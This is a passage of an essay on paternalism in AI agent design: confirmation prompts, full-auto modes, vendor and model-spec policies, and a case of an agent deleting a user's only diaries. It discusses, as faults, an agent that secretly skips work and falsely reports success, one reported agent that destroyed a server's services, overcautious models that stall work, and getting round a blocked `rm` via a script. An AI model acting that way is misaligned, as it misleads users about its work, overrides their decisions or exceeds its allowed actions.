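| Shiffrin | Disrespectful if the vendor thinks it judges better about the user's own files | Disrespectful, since the rating is a claim to judge better | Disrespectful if the vendor has the same motive |
| Darwall | Disrespectful if the user has refused it and can't lift it | Disrespectful, because this user has already chosen | Worse, because the user can't object to something they don't know about |
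| Quong | Mild at most, if the vendor mainly doubts the agent | The clearest case | Depends on whether the vendor doubts the user |
| Groll | Disrespectful if the vendor merely weighs the user's refusal | Disrespectful for the same reason | Disrespectful for the same reason |
| Cornell | Implies little about any one user | Implies that this user can't be trusted | Implies the same, if the user finds out |
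| Hanna | Permissible if it serves the user | Permissible, and it spares careful users | Permissible in principle, though secrecy often does harm |

The first agent is best for almost everyone. A developer who knows about the stop and uses the agent anyway has little to complain about, unless the vendor refuses a request to remove it. It also helps that the most natural explanation for the stop, that models sometimes get paths wrong, is about the product, so users can agree with it without thinking less of themselves. The agency couldn't explain the interlock this way, because the car was working properly and the interlock was there to change the driver's behavior.

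The second agent is harder to judge because a program's rating of a user isn't an opinion in the way a regulator's is. But its designers decided to sort users by how far to trust them, so on Quong's and Cornell's accounts it is the most insulting of the three. The rating may also be unfair. Someone who approves prompts in half a second may be careless, or may have seen the same test command two hundred times. Someone who undoes an agent's work may be paying close attention.

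Yet personal ratings, if accurate, leave most people alone. A uniform stop burdens everyone to protect a few, as the interlock did when it made lifelong belt wearers wait for a sensor. The program would give much less offense if it offered the information without acting on it. It might show the developer three deletions they approved last month and later reversed, and offer to require confirmation for deletions tonight.

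The third agent is the worst because its display is false and the developer has made plans based on it. This problem has little to do with paternalism. If the agent skipped the deletion of an old build folder and reported success, the developer might release software that doesn't work, or spend the morning looking for a bug that isn't there. A comparable car would start without a belt and then secretly limit its speed to twenty miles an hour on the freeway. The blocked prescribers in the hospital trial at least knew that their orders hadn't gone through.

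This is awkward for Hanna, because his principle would seem to allow the hidden checks if they prevented more harm than they caused. He can reply that people generally do better when they know what their tools are doing, which is true and probably covers most real cases. But I doubt that the developer's complaint would disappear if the hidden checks had a perfect record.

### What makes an override less insulting

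The interlock failed even though it was uniform and completely open, and everyone knew the reason for it. A uniform rule doesn't single you out as a fool, but it can still insult you by implying that everybody is one. Some people may find that easier to live with, while others who have always been careful may find it worse.

Openness matters more for software than for cars, because every driver noticed the interlock, while software can override a setting unnoticed. A developer who knows that an agent may stop can at least plan around it. Failing to disclose an override is sometimes harmless. Most people will be pleased to discover that a program kept their deleted files recoverable for a day. But a developer who was deleting customers' data because the law required it will not be, and may already have told somebody that the data was gone.

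Giving a reason helps if the reason is good and the user can act on it. "This command deletes your home directory if DIR is empty" lets the developer check the variable or fix the command. "For your safety" gives the developer nothing to check or fix, and mostly adds to the irritation. The reason also has to be the real one. If drivers had known in 1973 that the interlock was partly the result of a deal to delay airbags, the appeal to their safety might have annoyed them even more.

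An opt-out does the most to make a stop less insulting, because it addresses Darwall and Groll's shared complaint that the stop takes the decision away from a competent user. If the user can refuse the stop and that refusal is final, the decision remains theirs. Schlafly did not object to the warning light, which left her free to drive off. The interlock made drivers prove at every start that they had buckled up, and until the ban they could opt out only with a $4.98 gadget or the help of a willing mechanic. An opt-out should stay in force after the user chooses it once, and it shouldn't require them to admit to being reckless.

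Letting people turn off a protection means some of them will be harmed. Belt use in the 1974 cars fell as people disconnected the interlock, and those who did so were presumably the ones who most needed it. Some developers who switch off a deletion check will lose their files. If the loss falls only on them, it seems acceptable to leave them the choice, especially if the vendor can remove most of the danger without asking them for anything.

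Americans seem to have felt much the same about cars. In a 1978 survey described by the Transportation Research Board, they preferred automatic protection by two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up. Mandatory airbags would also have overridden their choices, and would have cost more, but airbags require no action from the driver. The software equivalent is the agent openly making a recoverable copy before it deletes files. The agent can keep working while the developer sleeps, and a user who really wants the files gone can turn the copies off.

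## Purchases, messages and workplace data: confirmations that protect other people

An agent can keep a copy of a file before deleting it, but it can't take back an email that someone has read. Emails, purchases and uploads also affect people other than the user, some of whom don't know the agent exists. Vendors of consumer and office agents often require confirmation for these actions whatever the user prefers. A user's choice to waive confirmations is a weaker reason to drop them here than for actions on the user's own files.

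### What ChatGPT asks before acting

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and act on them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised users "you're always in control", since ChatGPT would ask permission before taking consequential actions. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*, users had to actively supervise the agent while it sent an email, and it would refuse high-risk actions such as bank transfers. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its *ChatGPT agent* page directs people to ChatGPT Work instead. Spur, a customer-service software company, dates the replacement's launch to July 9, 2026.

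ChatGPT Work has a browser that runs on a remote computer, so a task can continue after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says users can choose "Always allow" to let it visit every website without asking, though OpenAI recommends against this. The setting covers only which sites the agent visits, so ChatGPT still asks before a step that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or account commitment, such as making a payment. OpenAI describes no setting that turns this confirmation off. If concert tickets go on sale at three in the morning while the user is asleep, the agent can add them to the basket, but they may sell out before the user confirms the purchase.

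OpenAI is more flexible about connected apps, which link ChatGPT to accounts such as the user's email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The standard menu for a whole account only goes up to the second-highest level, "Allow low-risk actions", but "Allow all actions" may be available for a single app or connected account. Some users can therefore let ChatGPT send email without asking, although OpenAI may still deny an action it considers sensitive.

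If confirmations are meant to protect other people, it seems odd to be stricter about bookings than about emails. A mistaken dinner booking mostly affects the user, while an email can reveal somebody else's secrets. OpenAI may trust the apps more because each one allows a known set of actions, whereas a browser can do almost anything and may load a page with hostile instructions. That would be a sensible reason, but it is about how reliable the agent is, not about who a mistake would harm.

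### Google's rules for developers, and Cursor's separate switch

Google offers a tool that lets its models operate a computer by looking at screenshots and proposing clicks. Outside developers build it into their products. Before the developer's program carries out a click, Google's safety system may label it as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. Google's *Computer use* lists seven categories of action that have safety policies: payments, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to data, privacy and cookie choices, and legal agreements.

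Developers can disable some of these policies, but Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) records that on June 25, 2026, Google added a warning that this doesn't guarantee that confirmations will stop. When the system requests confirmation, the developer's program must ask the user rather than answer on their behalf. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* states that the terms of service prohibit developers from bypassing these requests.

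This leaves users with little say over whether confirmations are waived. A developer who disables the policy on messages removes a protection from people who may never have known about it. Another developer may have a customer who understands the risks and never wants another prompt, but the developer can't promise that there won't be one.

In Google's sample instructions for developers, the agent writes the whole message or fills in the whole order, then asks for confirmation just before the final click. This is a sensible moment to ask because the user can read the finished email before approving it, which is much easier than judging a plan to send one. If the user is away, only the last step is left undone.

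Cursor, a coding tool, keeps a confirmation under its broadest setting, "Run Everything", but lets users switch it off separately. In a forum thread about a July 2026 release, *New Version 3.14.7 , why so many confirmation?*, a user complained about constant requests concerning files in the current project. According to the reply, the requests came from External-File Protection, which is on by default and requires confirmation before the agent creates or edits a file outside the open workspace. Users must confirm each file individually because they cannot allow a whole folder, and the feature may treat a folder as external if the user added it after opening the project.

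On a personal laptop, files outside the project usually belong to the user, so Cursor is right to provide the switch. Keeping it separate is also reasonable, since someone who lets the agent run any command in a project may not want it editing their tax records. The problem is the name "Run Everything", which suggests that the user has already agreed to edits outside the project. A user on a Google forum makes a similar complaint in *How to bypass confirmations for all commands?*, after choosing "Always Proceed" and listing the permitted commands but still getting prompts.

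### What belongs to the user

People can waive only their own claims. A homeowner can tell a builder not to bother with dust sheets, but can't make that decision for the family next door.

This principle could justify too many prompts, because almost everything affects somebody. A mistaken restaurant booking, for example, takes a table from another diner. Mill faced the same problem and held that a person's conduct stops being only their own business when it violates a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone else. The other diner has no complaint by that standard, because nobody owed them the table. An effect on another person limits the user's waiver only if the user, or the agent acting for them, would break an obligation to that person.

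Suppose Lena turns on full-auto and asks an agent to clear her inbox overnight. It sends her sister a curt reply, which embarrasses Lena and annoys her sister. People don't need permission to send curt emails, so Lena was entitled to take that risk. Then the agent forwards her sister's messages about her sister's divorce to a cousin. Lena couldn't have waived her sister's claim to confidentiality, even if she had read the settings carefully.

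A confirmation wouldn't have obtained the sister's consent either, because the program would have asked Lena. It would only have given Lena a chance to notice the mistake. The case for it therefore rests on Lena's duty to take care with her sister's secrets. She can't release herself from that duty because she owes it to her sister, just as a driver can't waive the duty to look before changing lanes.

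But people can often delegate a duty if the delegate does it well enough. Lena could ask a careful assistant to check her outgoing mail, or a program that was as good. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than its testers did. It may not do as well on emails about a divorce, where Lena knows things that no classifier does. Still, if a second model catches more harmful emails than Lena would after two hundred prompts, her sister is better off with the model. Concern for other people is therefore a reason to have an effective check, whether or not that check prompts the user.

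Suppose the agent spends $900 on a nonrefundable flight from an account that Lena shares with her husband, Omar. Joint accounts often let either person spend alone. If the couple are happy with that for travel, Lena can accept the risk of a bad purchase, though she may owe Omar something afterwards. If they have agreed to discuss anything over $500, neither Lena's waiver nor her click on a confirmation replaces Omar's agreement. A spending limit that they both set, with a message to Omar about any purchase above it, would protect him better than asking Lena.

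If Lena pays from her own account, Omar has no such claim. If she also told the agent to buy one particular ticket for under $300, she has already authorized that specific purchase. Asking again can still catch a wrong date, but that loss is mainly hers to risk. In a case like hers, OpenAI's confirmation before payments therefore needs another justification, such as concern for Lena herself or for OpenAI.

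Bookings can also spread other people's information. Kochar and colleagues describe an agent that books a trip by passing the user's name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them on to a hotel's agent. The user usually knows only the first agent in the chain. If Lena books for two, the agents would probably pass on Omar's details too, and she would not learn this from a confirmation that shows only the price.

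Users have the least authority to decide for themselves when an agent uploads their employer's data. Suppose Lena's agent sends her company's customer list to an outside website to convert it to another format. This may compromise the customers' privacy and lose the company some of their business. Lena's approval counts only if the company has authorized her to share the list, so the confirmation prompt may be going to the wrong person. Even the company may not be free to approve the upload, because it may have promised customers to keep their details private.

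### Why an employer's ban isn't paternalism

Companies have several ways to limit what agents do with their data. The old ChatGPT agent was off by default for Enterprise customers, and OpenAI let workspace owners grant access by role and request blocks on specific websites. In ChatGPT's current apps, members of a managed workspace don't get the "Always allow" button that some personal users see when they approve an action. That difference fits the principle, since an employee isn't entitled to waive a check on the employer's accounts.

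Companies can also build their own agents inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, these agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, though the builder can configure this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business* adds that builders can restrict particular actions, for example by letting an agent email only addresses at one domain. Such a limit may be better than an approval prompt, because an agent that can email only colleagues can run unattended with little risk of sending the customer list to a stranger.

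An administrator may ban full-auto altogether because the company owns the database and is responsible for what happens to it. The company can decide who may let a program work on it unattended, just as it decides who can sign checks. The ban doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition for paternalism, since its purpose is to protect the company and its customers rather than to improve the employee's life. The employee also had no prior claim to run an unattended agent on those systems. The same reasoning applies to the organization-set prompts that still appear in Claude Code's bypass mode.

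The ban may still be a mistake. An engineer may understand the agent much better than the administrator does and may lose hours to a rule that protects nothing. That is a good reason to change the rule, but the engineer's complaint is about bad management, unlike that of a driver whose own car wouldn't start.

An employer is being paternalistic if it stops agents from answering email in the evening so that its staff will rest, though they may be relieved. If it forbids employees to use full-auto for hobby projects on their own laptops, it is restricting the use of things it doesn't own.

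The principle limits employers too. A company may let agents send messages without review and accept the risk to its own reputation. If those messages go out under employees' names, it also risks their reputations, so it should ask them first or have the agent write in the company's name.

### When the vendor is protecting itself

Vendors have their own reasons to ask before an agent makes a payment. A wrong purchase can lead to refund requests, support calls and bad publicity, even if the user accepted the risk. Contracts reduce some of this exposure. Google's terms for the Business Edition of *Gemini Enterprise*, its office product, make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything they do. But those terms don't bind a stranger who receives a damaging message from an agent, or a journalist who writes about it.

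A confirmation also leaves evidence that the user approved the action. People approve nearly all of a coding agent's permission requests, often without much attention, so this evidence may help the vendor more than the confirmation protects the user. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this influences vendors' designs, and the same prompt may benefit the vendor, the user and other people.

Self-interest is in one way the more respectful motive, because a vendor that refuses to offer unattended payments on the grounds that refunds are expensive doesn't claim to know the customer's interests better than the customer does. The vendor is no more paternalistic than Shiffrin's friend who refuses to help with the shelves because he is tired. Companies often decline to sell things, and customers can look elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser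 agent with a mode called "Skip all approvals".

The vendor can still do wrong by presenting such a rule as care for the user. If Lena believes that the prompt exists to protect her savings, she may offer to use a card with a $300 limit and be puzzled when this changes nothing. If she had known that the vendor was worried about refunds, she could have offered to give up her claim to one, or bought the service from someone else. The false reason makes it harder for her to bargain or plan. On Cornell's account, it also insults her needlessly, because it implies that she can't look after her money, which the vendor may not believe.

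However, few rules have a single motive, and companies can't list every motive. A shop that asks customers to hold the handrail is worried about both injuries and lawsuits, and nobody feels deceived by the sign. The label seems harmless when the reason it gives is true and would be enough to keep the rule. Using the label is wrong, though usually only slightly, when the vendor would drop the rule as soon as its lawyers and accountants were satisfied, or would keep it for someone who had removed the danger to themselves.

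OpenAI promised users control at launch. They can refuse each booking, which is a kind of control, but they can't choose to stop being asked. "ChatGPT will always ask you before it pays" would have been a more accurate promise, and almost as attractive.

A candid notice for a payment prompt could say: "We ask before every payment. Wrong payments cost us money and lead to complaints, and some involve other people's accounts. We can't reliably tell which, so you can't turn this off." A user may dislike that answer, but it makes clear that being competent won't exempt them. It also holds the vendor to its stated reasons, because part of the excuse no longer applies if the program later becomes able to tell a personal account from a joint one.

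### What users say they want

Vendors might reply that most people like confirmations anyway. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

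In 15 percent of the answers, people wanted the system to do the entire task, and in 16 percent they wanted it to do none of it. The share wanting complete automation was 25.3 percent for communication, 21.1 percent for travel and 17 percent for personal finance. Vendors tend to insist on confirmations in these areas. But the answers don't show how many people would give up those confirmations, because someone may want an agent to write the whole email and still want to press "Send".

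Some people asked to keep final approval when they described how they would like the system to work. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer what they call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps authority over important decisions. Only 8.8 percent of the usable answers (about 190 of 2,156) explicitly reserved review, approval or final authority. That probably understates the preference, since nobody had asked about approval directly and people may have taken it for granted. Still, the figure is much too low to support a claim that nearly everyone wants to confirm each purchase.

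The survey has other limits. Its participants were unusually familiar with AI, and they were imagining an agent rather than waiting for a real one to finish a job. Those who wanted no automation at all weren't asked how the system should work.

If 90 percent of people wanted confirmations before payments, that would be a good reason to have them on by default, but not to force them on everyone. The 90 percent can keep the default, and they lose nothing if others switch it off for their own accounts. Forcing confirmations on people who decline them requires a further reason, such as Omar's share of the money or real doubt that the person understood the choice. A majority's wish to skip confirmations wouldn't settle the matter either, because Lena's sister keeps her claim to confidentiality even if 90 percent of users would rather not check their outgoing mail.

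Another result suggests that users' preferences may not protect other people well. Participants rated how much each activity affected the well-being of people they cared about, and after adjustment for other factors, this rating didn't predict how much automation they wanted. They may have cared about these effects but trusted the agent to act considerately, and the question left out strangers such as an employer's customers. Still, a vendor can't assume that people will choose more caution when someone else could be harmed.

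A vendor might also worry about people who don't really choose the waiver. A scammer on the phone could talk an elderly man into switching off payment confirmations, and he would bear the loss. A soft paternalist can support a safeguard such as a day's delay before the change takes effect or a call to a relative he has named. These measures test whether the decision is his, and the vendor doesn't interfere further once he has confirmed it the next day.

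## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft tell their models about a user's choices

Even under a full-auto setting, a model can stop to ask a question and leave an overnight job unfinished. Whether it stops depends on its instructions and training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document about how they want their models to behave.

### Why a model asks when no rule requires it

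OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) reports that when Cursor tested GPT-5 that year, the model sometimes handed a long task back to the user for clarification or next steps, which slowed the work down. Cursor reduced this by telling the model more about the product, including that users could undo or reject its edits. The model had apparently been asking partly because its instructions didn't indicate that mistakes would be easy to fix.

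A Codex user, lasertiger, makes the opposite and more alarming complaint. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports asking the agent for a reboot and losing more than $10,000. (Systemd is the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines.) This is one person's account, but it shows the risk in training a model to ask less, since some of the questions that annoy people on long tasks would have been welcome here.

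How often a model asks the user questions depends partly on its instructions, which the company behind a product sends to the model in a block of text that users normally don't see. OpenAI's guide recommends that a model need much less uncertainty to ask before using a tool that deletes files than before using one that searches them. In auto mode, Anthropic instructs the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions. If the user's full-auto setting isn't included in this text, the model may have no information that the user has waived anything.

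Training also affects how a model treats a user's choices. Developers reward some responses over others, and the model carries what it learns into situations beyond the training examples. A model rewarded for pausing before deleting a production database may also pause before deleting build files. If most of its training was in conversations, where the user can answer a question in a few seconds, it may ask just as readily when the user has gone to bed.

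### The status of each document

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the philosopher Amanda Askell mostly wrote, relies heavily on describing the character and judgment that Anthropic hopes Claude will have. OpenAI's Model Spec consists more of principles and rules of action, ranked by authority. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), thinks OpenAI's revision of October 29, 2026 widened the difference between the two companies' approaches.

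The Spec describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*), so when Codex asks an unwanted question, it may be failing to follow the Spec.

Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct is a 37-page draft meant to guide its models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft published the draft in September and had not yet used it in training at that point (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

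### Whose decision it is

Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, including ones Claude would not make. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. Claude should point out when a plan looks mistaken, then respect the decision. Anthropic also lists lecturing, moralizing and needless caveats among the failings of an overcautious model.

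Anthropic's guidance is much closer to Mill than to Conly, though not quite as strict as Feinberg, who would not weigh a sufficiently voluntary choice about one's own affairs against other considerations. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being, and the word "generally" in its guidance allows exceptions.

In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". This is very similar to Shiffrin's account of paternalism. OpenAI also wants GPT to go beyond literal obedience and consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, GPT can mention that they might regret it. But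 it should not act as if the user had already made the choice it expects them to make.

That last condition matters because people who override a choice often claim to be serving what the chooser would want after reflection, and a capable model could produce a convincing prediction of this for almost any user. OpenAI lets the model use such a prediction as a reason to speak but not as a substitute for the user's answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a related aim of the revision, to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

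OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to pick which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument concerns society's good, but it applies at least as well to a person's own files, because OpenAI has even less standing to decide which old letters are worth keeping.

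Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. "Autonomy" here presumably means the model's freedom to act alone, so this priority differs from Anthropic's respect for the user's autonomy and can conflict with it. A user who turns on full-auto has chosen to stop controlling the agent's individual actions. Putting human control first could mean obeying that choice or giving the user another chance to decide.

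### When an action can't be undone

Anthropic's constitution recognizes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, since that is usually when pausing is most worth the time. Claude should check approvals of consequential actions against the other information it has, especially when the action is irrevocable.

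OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version before the reorganization, describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI classes this as a misunderstanding of the task and recommends clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about the user's goals. It also asks for extra care with hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version says GPT should check when it expects that the person might not endorse the request on reflection, and should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

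OpenAI also changed how firmly the model should hold to one of these principles. The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, and three of the levels matter here:

- Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, including OpenAI through its own messages to the model.
- A user can override a user-level default, but only explicitly.
- Context alone can override a guideline. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

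In October 2026 the principle "Control and communicate side effects" moved from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it made no practical difference because users could already authorize side effects. The change does at least make it clearer that a user can tell the model to accept side effects it would otherwise avoid.

It is less clear whether turning on full-auto counts as telling the model, because the setting is a switch in the surrounding program. If the program passes it on as an explicit instruction not to ask, the model can follow that. Otherwise the model has to infer the user's wishes from context, which is enough to override a guideline but not a user-level default. A vendor could avoid the uncertainty by stating the waiver, and exactly what it covers, in the model's instructions.

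The new Spec has a root-level rule that GPT must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This protects people whose real machines resemble test environments. A developer using a disposable container therefore needs to tell the model that the files don't matter, because the model shouldn't assume so from a folder named "test".

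None of this lets a model break a product's fixed rules to help a user. Microsoft's draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal. OpenAI similarly tells GPT not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If a hard stop blocks `rm`, the agent shouldn't delete the same folder with a Python script, even if the user would welcome it. It should report the block and continue with any work it can still do.

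### The only copy of some old diaries

Suppose Marta understands her agent well and has turned on full-auto. Her laptop is nearly full, so before going to bed she asks the agent to clean it up. A folder called "old stuff" holds the only copies of her diaries, letters and photographs from her twenties. Nobody else has a claim to them. The product would let the agent delete the folder, so whether it does depends on the model.

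Much depends on what she wrote. The last column of the table applies only the priority that Microsoft gives to human control.

| Marta's request | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up my laptop" | Leave the folder alone, or ask | Ask, as in the desktop example | Leave the folder until she has chosen |
| "Clean up my laptop and delete 'old stuff'" | Her decision, but a destructive one, so a pause may be worthwhile | Mention the missing backup, then follow her answer | Could favor deleting or asking |
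| The same, plus "I know it's the only copy" | Delete it | Delete it | Most naturally, delete it |

With the shortest request, Marta hasn't decided anything about her diaries. Deleting them would misread her request, and full-auto doesn't make a vague instruction specific. The agent can remove old installers and temporary files, leave the diary folder alone, and list it in the morning as something she might want to delete.

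If a user tells an agent to delete a folder and says she knows it's the only copy, she already knows the one fact that might have changed her mind. The only remaining reason to hesitate is that she might regret the deletion when she's seventy. OpenAI's guidance doesn't allow the agent to override her decision for that reason, and Anthropic's preference for autonomy also favors respecting it. Anthropic's concern for long-term well-being might justify a brief remark while she is still there, but it is hard to see how it could justify keeping the folder.

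The middle request is the difficult one. Marta named the folder, so she probably wants it gone. But people forget what is in old folders, and she may think her diaries are backed up on a drive she threw out years ago. The agent can't look for a drive in her desk drawer, so it can truthfully say only that it found no other copy on the disks and accounts it could check.

If she is still at the keyboard, the agent should mention this and let her answer. That would take a few seconds and tell her something she may not know. Mill would not object, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance supports it.

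If Marta is asleep when the agent asks the same question, the folder stays on her disk until morning. OpenAI's distinction between helping a user reflect and deciding for them largely depends on the user being there to reflect. Anthropic acknowledges the downsides of waiting but doesn't say how much weight a model should give to a user having waived confirmations in advance when it considers pausing. A careful model following this guidance could delete the folder because the decision is Marta's, or keep it because the loss would be permanent.

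Keeping the folder overnight seems better here, as long as the agent does the rest of the cleanup, because Marta can delete the folder in seconds the next morning but can't rewrite the diaries. If she needed the space for something that had to finish overnight, and the agent can't free enough elsewhere, it should follow her instruction. Her instruction was specific, the agent only suspects that she forgot something, and waiting would defeat her purpose.

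Moving the folder to the trash instead of deleting it usually frees no space until somebody empties the trash. If Marta is deleting the diaries because her children use the laptop, she may not want them in the trash either. Anthropic tells Claude not to do something other than what the person requested unless they ask for it, and to be open about anything it declines to do. If the agent keeps a copy, it has to tell her, preferably at the top of its report.

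### Warning someone before they leave

On many tasks, a model can voice a concern and carry on, without overriding the user's choice or causing much inconvenience. For example, it can tell a developer that another library would be easier to maintain and still install the one they chose. The developer can read the comment later and change the library if they agree.

This works badly for deletions. If Marta reads the warning in the morning, after the agent has erased her diaries, it is too late for her to act on it. Anthropic's advice about pausing just before a destructive action may not suit an overnight job, because that moment could come at three in the morning. The agent would do better to look through the folders at the start and raise any problem within the first minute.

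What the agent asks also matters. If it asks "Should I delete the photographs too, or only the documents?", it is checking what Marta meant. She might say to keep the photographs, and the agent would then delete only the documents instead of deleting the whole folder or leaving it alone. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" gives her no new information. It is asking only whether she has changed her mind, and she has to defend a decision she has already made.

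A model can easily make a request for confirmation look like a request for clarification. If Marta has written that the folder is her only copy and the agent asks whether she meant to include the diaries, her instruction was probably already clear. It is reasonable to treat the question as a request for confirmation if "stop" is the only answer that would change what the agent does.

Telling her that there is no backup doesn't clarify what she meant, but it may give her a new reason to reconsider. Once she has heard it, repeating it is no better than asking "Are you sure?"

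Users are probably also more likely to give a considered answer to a question about meaning, since Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its permission prompts. The comparison is imperfect because plans are longer and give people more to disagree with.

### What a rule misses and what a model may misjudge

Claude Code's fixed deletion prompt wouldn't help Marta. It covers the home directory itself, but not an ordinary folder inside it unless the agent is working in that folder. Because the program compares paths, not the value of the files, it would stop the agent from clearing replaceable build files with an unguarded variable but let the agent erase thirty-year-old diaries without asking.

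A model can do better because it can read file names, notice that no backup is connected, and take account of Marta's remark an hour earlier that she had copied everything to another disk. No list of protected folders could anticipate what every user keeps in "old stuff". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants its models to exercise "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

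But judgment of this kind is hard to predict. With a fixed rule, Marta could check before she goes to bed whether the model will stop to ask about her diaries, and plan her evening accordingly. When the model uses judgment instead, the same request might go through on Monday and stall on Tuesday, or start stalling after an update whose changelog doesn't mention the change. These companies have published their principles, but a principle such as "check when appropriate" doesn't tell her whether the job will finish.

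Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have overdetermined answers and don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. This matters most for requests like Marta's middle one, in which she names the folder, doesn't mention a backup and goes to sleep. Almost any sensible principle protects her diaries from a vague instruction to clean up, and almost any that respects her authority lets her delete them once she has acknowledged that they are the only copy. An example based on the middle request would be much more useful.

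The model may also misjudge Marta. Suppose she writes "delete everything from the years with Tom" at one in the morning, with several typing errors. She might be drunk, or heartbroken and likely to regret it, but she might equally have made the decision months ago and be typing on a small phone. The model has only a few lines of text to go on, whereas a doctor assessing a patient's capacity can talk to the patient and ask a colleague for a second opinion.

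OpenAI's angry email example supports saying something to Marta once. Refusing because she sounds upset would require much better evidence, and would insult her by singling her out as unfit to decide. The model's memory of earlier conversations doesn't meet that standard. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants GPT to use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request. Marta may have kept every photograph for twenty years, but that is weak evidence about whether she meant what she said tonight.

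Marta can contest the model's judgment by replying, "I mean it, delete them," which is much quicker than asking a vendor to change a rule, but she has to be awake to do it. If the next model asks again, there may be no setting for her to change, and the reason the model gives for asking may not be the real one. People who are good at phrasing requests will also get fewer questions than people who aren't, even if both understand the risk equally well.

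A vendor could reduce these problems by fixing in advance how the model may use its judgment. For example, it could promise that under full-auto the model will raise any concern about irreplaceable files once, at the start of a run. If nobody answers, the model would delete what the user had specifically named, leave the rest, and list both in its report. The model would still have to judge which files look irreplaceable, because a fixed rule does that badly. Marta would lose her diaries under this policy if she named the folder and left before the question appeared. She might prefer a version that keeps such files until morning. A vendor could offer both, as long as she can see which one she has chosen before she goes to bed.
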